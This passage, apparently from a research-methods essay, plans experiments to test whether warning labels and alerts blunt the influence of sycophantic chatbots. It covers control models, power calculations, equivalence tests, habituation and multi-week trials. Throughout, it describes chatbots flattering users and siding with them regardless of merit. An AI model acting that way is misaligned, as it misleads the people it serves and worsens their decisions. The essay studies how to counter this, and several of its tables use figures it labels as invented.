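share removed = 1 − (sycophantic − neutral, with warning) ÷ (sycophantic − neutral, without warning).

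Here that is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percent.

An experiment with only the sycophantic model would find a fall from 5.2 to 5.0 and nothing else. That fall could mean very different things, depending on what happens with the neutral model:

| Neutral model, no warning | Neutral model, warning | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 4.4 | 25% |
| 4.4 | 4.2 | 0% |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 100% |

If the warning lowers the neutral ratings from 4.4 to 4.2, it makes people less sure of themselves whichever model they use and gives no particular protection against flattery. If those ratings are 5.0 with or without the warning, the flattery added only 0.2 points and the warning removed all of it.

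The neutral model also lets one experiment compare the label with the main alternative, which is to fix the chatbot. In the original example, the label lowers people's ratings by 0.2 points, and replacing the model lowers them by 0.8.

The share is unreliable when sycophancy has little influence without a warning, because dividing by a number close to zero magnifies chance differences. Researchers should therefore always report the change in points too, and calculate the share only if that influence is clearly above zero.

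### Building the two models

A chatbot without special instructions already leans toward the user, so a neutral one needs an extra step. Ibrahim, Hafner and their co-authors first had a model with no instructions about taking sides write a reply, then prompted a model again to remove any validating language.

Researchers also have to check that people notice the difference in sycophancy between the chatbots being compared. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides a questionnaire for this. In one test, people's ratings of a highly sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot differed by 2.32 standard deviations, a very large gap. Researchers should give the questionnaire at the end of the experiment, since asking people about flattery could itself act as a warning.

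One group sees the warning above the neutral model, but the warning hardly applies to that model. The experiment needs this group because a law requiring banners on every chatbot would also cover those that rarely flatter users.

### What to measure

Participants should rate how far they were in the right once before the chat and again after it. Adjusting for the first rating makes the experiment more sensitive. If the two ratings correlate at r, the adjustment reduces the number of people needed by a fraction r², or about half when r is 0.7. Some people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, so a rougher first question could be safer. Conlon and Schwardmann asked only which way people were leaning. Among participants who didn't chat, that answer predicted the final choice in all 30 tasks, significantly in 29.

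Participants risk nothing by giving a rating, so the experiment also needs a choice with real consequences. Orchinik and Rand used a donation to one of two charities. In a study of quarrels, researchers could give participants a small bonus and let them decide whether to spend some of it on a gift for the other person. They could also give participants time to write that person a message, then ask a week later whether they had sent it.

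Participants should also answer some questions that have known correct answers, such as how much tax someone owes, because questions about a family quarrel don't. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, chatting with the standard model improved participants' accuracy on such tasks by 0.12 standard deviations, even though the model was sycophantic. People could lose that benefit if a warning led them to ignore the chatbot.

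Questions about trust and objectivity should come after the influence measures and be analyzed separately. If researchers combined them into one score, a fall in trust could make a warning look effective even if nobody had decided differently. It also helps to ask whether people want the same chatbot for a later decision. Conlon and Schwardmann asked this in a way that gave participants a reason to answer truthfully.

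### Cases where the user is right

A good warning helps people reject undeserved approval without making them doubt everything. Orchinik and Rand call for research on this difference between discernment and general scepticism. To measure it, researchers need cases where the participant's first view is correct and cases where it is wrong. Factual questions supply both. For moral questions, they could use written dilemmas on which a large panel of readers agreed, including some where the panel sided with the person telling the story.

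The next table gives invented percentages of people who keep their original view after talking to the sycophantic model.

| | Original view right | Original view wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95 | 80 | 15 |
| Warning that improves judgement | 93 | 60 | 33 |
| Warning that causes general distrust | 75 | 60 | 15 |

Both warnings raise the share of people who give up a mistaken view by 20 percentage points. But the warning that produces general distrust also raises the share who give up a correct view by 20 points, so users' judgement is no better than before. The two warnings would look equally good in an experiment that included only mistaken users.

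Warned people who use the neutral model may instead dismiss accurate corrections, as DiGiuseppe and Robison found with economic misconceptions. Researchers can detect this with the tax question and others like it if they look separately at people whose first answer was wrong.

### Testing for backfire

The burden of disclosure would be most likely to appear if the chatbot admitted its own bias, so the experiment needs a version in which it does. Some participants would then tell the chatbot their decision, and others would enter it on a separate page the chatbot could not access. Everyone would rate how uncomfortable it was, or would have been, to reject the advice. If the admission makes people follow the advice more often only when they have to tell the chatbot their decision, social pressure is the likely reason.

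The same version can test whether candour raises trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took disclaimers on AI content as signs of honesty. One felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Researchers should ask people how honest the chatbot seemed, but it is more important to measure whether they follow its bad advice more often after the admission than without it.

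Alerts on particular replies may also lead users to assume that replies without alerts are safe. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) had 45 frequent users of ChatGPT and Claude install a browser extension. It sent their conversations to a second model, which looked for flattery and 13 other problems. The extension recorded problems silently for a week, then displayed them for a week. One participant reported feeling "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". Participants also said they sought other viewpoints less often in the second week (2.93 out of 5, down from 3.64).

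That fall may have other causes, since there was no control group and the two surveys asked about different periods. But misplaced reassurance would matter, because the detector was often wrong. In a check against 100 hand-labelled conversations, it correctly judged whether there was a problem 75 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a second human reader.

Researchers can test whether an alert system makes its misses more harmful by randomly hiding, say, one in five alerts. They would then compare two groups: people with the system who get sycophantic replies whose alerts were hidden, and people without the system who get similar replies. If the people with the system follow these replies more often, it makes its misses more harmful.

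The last check needs no participants. It compares the model's replies with and without a sentence about the warning in its instructions. If the model sides with the user half the time without the sentence, detecting a rise or fall of 5 percentage points would take about 1,570 replies with each version of the instructions. These should answer 1,570 different messages, because repeated replies to the same message tend to be alike.

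Even if the model can't see the banner, its replies may change because warned users ask for different things, such as the sister's side of the story. The experiment should let the chatbot answer such requests, since prompting them is one way a warning could work. Raters who don't know which group a conversation came from should also check how sycophantic the replies were.

### How many people the experiment needs

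Researchers conventionally want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. To compare two groups, they need about

15.7 ÷ d²

people in each, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², in which 1.96 comes from the 5 percent test and 0.84 from the 80 percent chance.

Testing whether a warning reduces the influence of sycophancy requires comparing two differences. This involves four uncertain averages instead of two, so the number of people needed in each of the four groups doubles to about 31.4 ÷ d², where d is the amount of influence removed.

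| Effect in standard deviations | Per group, to compare two groups | Per group, to test influence removed | Total for all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 700 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
| 0.08 | 2,450 | 4,900 | 19,600 |

Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 people per group so they could detect an effect of 0.15, but the estimated effects of the two sycophancy warnings on self-perceived rightness were only 0.08 and 0.09.

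The less sycophancy influences users, the more people the experiment needs to detect a warning's effect. If sycophancy raises self-perceived rightness by 0.6 standard deviations, a warning that removes a quarter of that influence has an effect of 0.15, and 5,600 people are enough. If sycophancy raises it by only 0.3, removing a quarter has an effect of just under 0.08, and the experiment needs more than 20,000 people. Adjusting for ratings from before the chat could roughly halve these numbers. Tests of discernment need even more people if the researchers want to know whether the warning works differently for users who were right and users who were wrong.

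### When "no effect" is a finding

As Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out, researchers often wrongly conclude that an effect is absent because their result wasn't significant.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered a rule that did this only for benefits. A full equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against the smallest benefit worth having and one against a harm of the same size. If both are significant at the 5 percent level, researchers can treat the effect as too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies between that harm and that benefit.

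Suppose the limits are 0.15 standard deviations either way and each of the four groups has 1,400 people. If the warning appears to remove 0.02, the interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.11, which is inside the limits, so the warning makes no worthwhile difference. If it appears to remove 0.08, the interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.17, which rules out neither zero nor a worthwhile benefit, so the researchers need more data. To have an 80 percent chance of a clear answer when the true effect is zero, they need slightly more people, about 1,520 per group.

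Statistics alone can't settle the smallest worthwhile effect, because choosing it is a judgement about people's lives. In back pain research, according to *Making 'null effects' informative*, it is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, because that is where patients start to say they feel slightly better. For quarrels, researchers could measure how much higher repair intent is among people who later apologise than among those who don't.

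For now, a threshold based on the share of the model's influence that a warning removes is more sensible than a fixed number of standard deviations, because a warning that halves a small influence can fall short of a fixed threshold. Removing a quarter of the influence seems a reasonable minimum for an unobtrusive banner, but a more intrusive alert should remove more.

### What happens when people see the warning every day

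An experiment with a single conversation measures how people react to a warning the first time they see it. Users of a chat product would see it many times, and people tend to respond less to things they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation.

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured habituation over three weeks. They had 102 students install and review phone apps from a website and told them to reject any app that asked for one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos. Students saw about five permission notices a day. At the start, they rejected 87 percent of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, those whose notices always looked the same rejected only 55 percent, while those whose notices kept changing in appearance, for example in colour or animation, rejected 76 percent. Responses recovered somewhat after a day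 or more without notices.

No student was harmed by a dangerous app, so some may have concluded that the notices were false alarms. Vance and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, because students who saw changing notices weren't harmed either, yet they kept responding. Chatbot users would have even more reason to ignore a warning, since they rarely find out that they followed flattering advice. A banner is also always on the screen and doesn't require any particular action. *The Transparency Trap* reports signs that people familiar with AI products already treat warnings at the top of the screen as background.

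### A trial over several weeks

Researchers can separate a warning's first impression from its lasting effect by varying when people see it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) recommends this for trials of tools that advise doctors and other decision-makers. In this design, some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest start or stop at randomly chosen times. Of the 274 trials Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

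The same plan works for a warning. Here are invented percentages of sycophantic suggestions that people follow in the fourth week:

| When people see the warning | Suggestions followed in week four |
|---|---|
| Never | 70% |
| For the first time in week four | 58% |
| In all four weeks | 66% |
| In the first three weeks only | 72% |

The immediate effect is a reduction of 12 percentage points (70 to 58). Habituation reverses 8 of those points (58 to 66), so the reduction is only 4 points once the warning has been up for a month. People who lose the warning end up 2 points worse than those who never had it, perhaps because they had come to rely on it. Wang and Baiocchi call this last comparison the skilling effect.

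To calculate the share of influence removed, researchers would have to run all four schedules with both models, which makes eight groups. With 1,400 people in each, the trial needs about 11,200 people to finish it. That many would be hard for a university to recruit, but not for a company with hundreds of millions of users. The researchers should assign people, rather than conversations, to groups, because someone who reads a warning in one conversation may remember it in the next.

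Several trials have kept people talking to experimental chatbots for weeks, although none of them tested a warning:

- Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, collected more than 300,000 messages from 981 people over four weeks.
- Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 UK adults to chat every weekday for four weeks, and 89 percent completed the study.
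- In the three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and their co-authors, 84 percent of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 conversations.

The chatbot's influence may also change over such a period. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people at first rated models that tried to build a relationship as more engaging than models that avoided it, by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Researchers therefore need to include the neutral model in every week of the trial. Otherwise, they could mistake a fall in the chatbot's influence for a delayed effect of the warning.

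People's behavior is more informative here than their opinions of the warning. In the study by Elangovan and colleagues, 44 of 45 participants agreed that the extension had made them more aware of possible harms. But they asked for a source, checked a claim or challenged the chatbot after only 10.8 percent of visibly flagged replies, compared with 8.7 percent when the flags were hidden, and the change was not significant across participants. The researchers could make this comparison because the detector also ran while its flags were hidden. A larger trial should run the detector in every group, including those that don't see the flags.

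A follow-up a month later should ask whether people apologised and how the relationship is now. It can also show what happens once the warning is gone. In Elangovan and colleagues' study, 26 participants said two to three weeks afterwards that they checked chatbot answers more than they had before the study. They had not reported more checking while the extension was active. Only a control group could establish whether the extension caused this.

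### Privacy and consent

When a user tells a chatbot about a quarrel with their sister, the log contains private details about both of them, and the sister hasn't agreed to take part in the test. Elangovan and colleagues stored conversations with their participants' consent. Of the 419 people who began the eligibility survey, 134 met the requirements and 45 completed the study. Participants had to be willing to share their conversations, so people with the most sensitive conversations may have been the least likely to join.

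Researchers could have a program on the user's device classify each exchange and send back only counts, such as how many sycophantic replies the user challenged. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built their alert system on a freely available model partly to make this possible later. But nobody could then check the classifications against the original text, so a smaller group of users would have to agree to share their conversations.

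Making a model worse on purpose is harder to justify in a trial that lasts several weeks than in a short experiment. After a short experiment, researchers can explain what they did, as Ibrahim and colleagues did when they told participants that the chatbot's support was not a real judgement of their conflict. In a longer trial, a user might end a friendship before hearing the explanation. A product trial can avoid most of this problem by using the company's current model as the sycophantic version and a corrected model as the neutral one. Nobody then gets worse advice than they would have got anyway, but the models will differ less, so the trial needs more people.

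Participants have to consent, but a consent form that mentions flattery would also warn the control group. The form could instead say that versions of the assistant differ in how they give advice and that some of the advice may be poor, and researchers could explain the study fully at the end. They should exclude conversations about abuse or self-harm, monitor the rest for signs of harm, and decide in advance what would make them stop the trial.

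### Results that would count for and against labels

Researchers should write down before the trial how they will interpret each result. Otherwise, they could call almost any outcome a success. This table treats a one-quarter reduction in the influence as the smallest worthwhile effect.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The warning removes at least a quarter of the influence, still does so in week four, and doesn't reduce accuracy | Strong support for the label |
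| Trust falls, but the data rule out a removal of a quarter or more | The label informs people but doesn't protect them |
| People give up correct views as often as mistaken ones | The label causes general distrust and could do harm on a chatbot that gives good advice |
| The warning works in the first week but not in the fourth | A permanent banner is a poor choice. An occasional or changing warning deserves its own test |
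| People with alerts follow unflagged sycophantic replies more often | The alerts help only if the gain on flagged replies is larger than this loss |
| People follow bad advice more often after the chatbot admits its bias | The admission backfires, whatever it does to trust |
| The interval includes both zero and a quarter | The trial was too small to decide |

Judging the first result requires the interval as well as the estimate. If the warning appears to remove 30 percent of the influence but the interval runs from 2 to 58 percent, the warning probably has some effect, but that effect may be too small. The strictest standard would require the whole interval to lie above 25 percent, and only a very large trial or a very effective warning could meet it. A regulator might reasonably accept weaker evidence for a banner that is cheap and easy to remove, provided that the measures of accuracy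 and discernment rule out serious harm.
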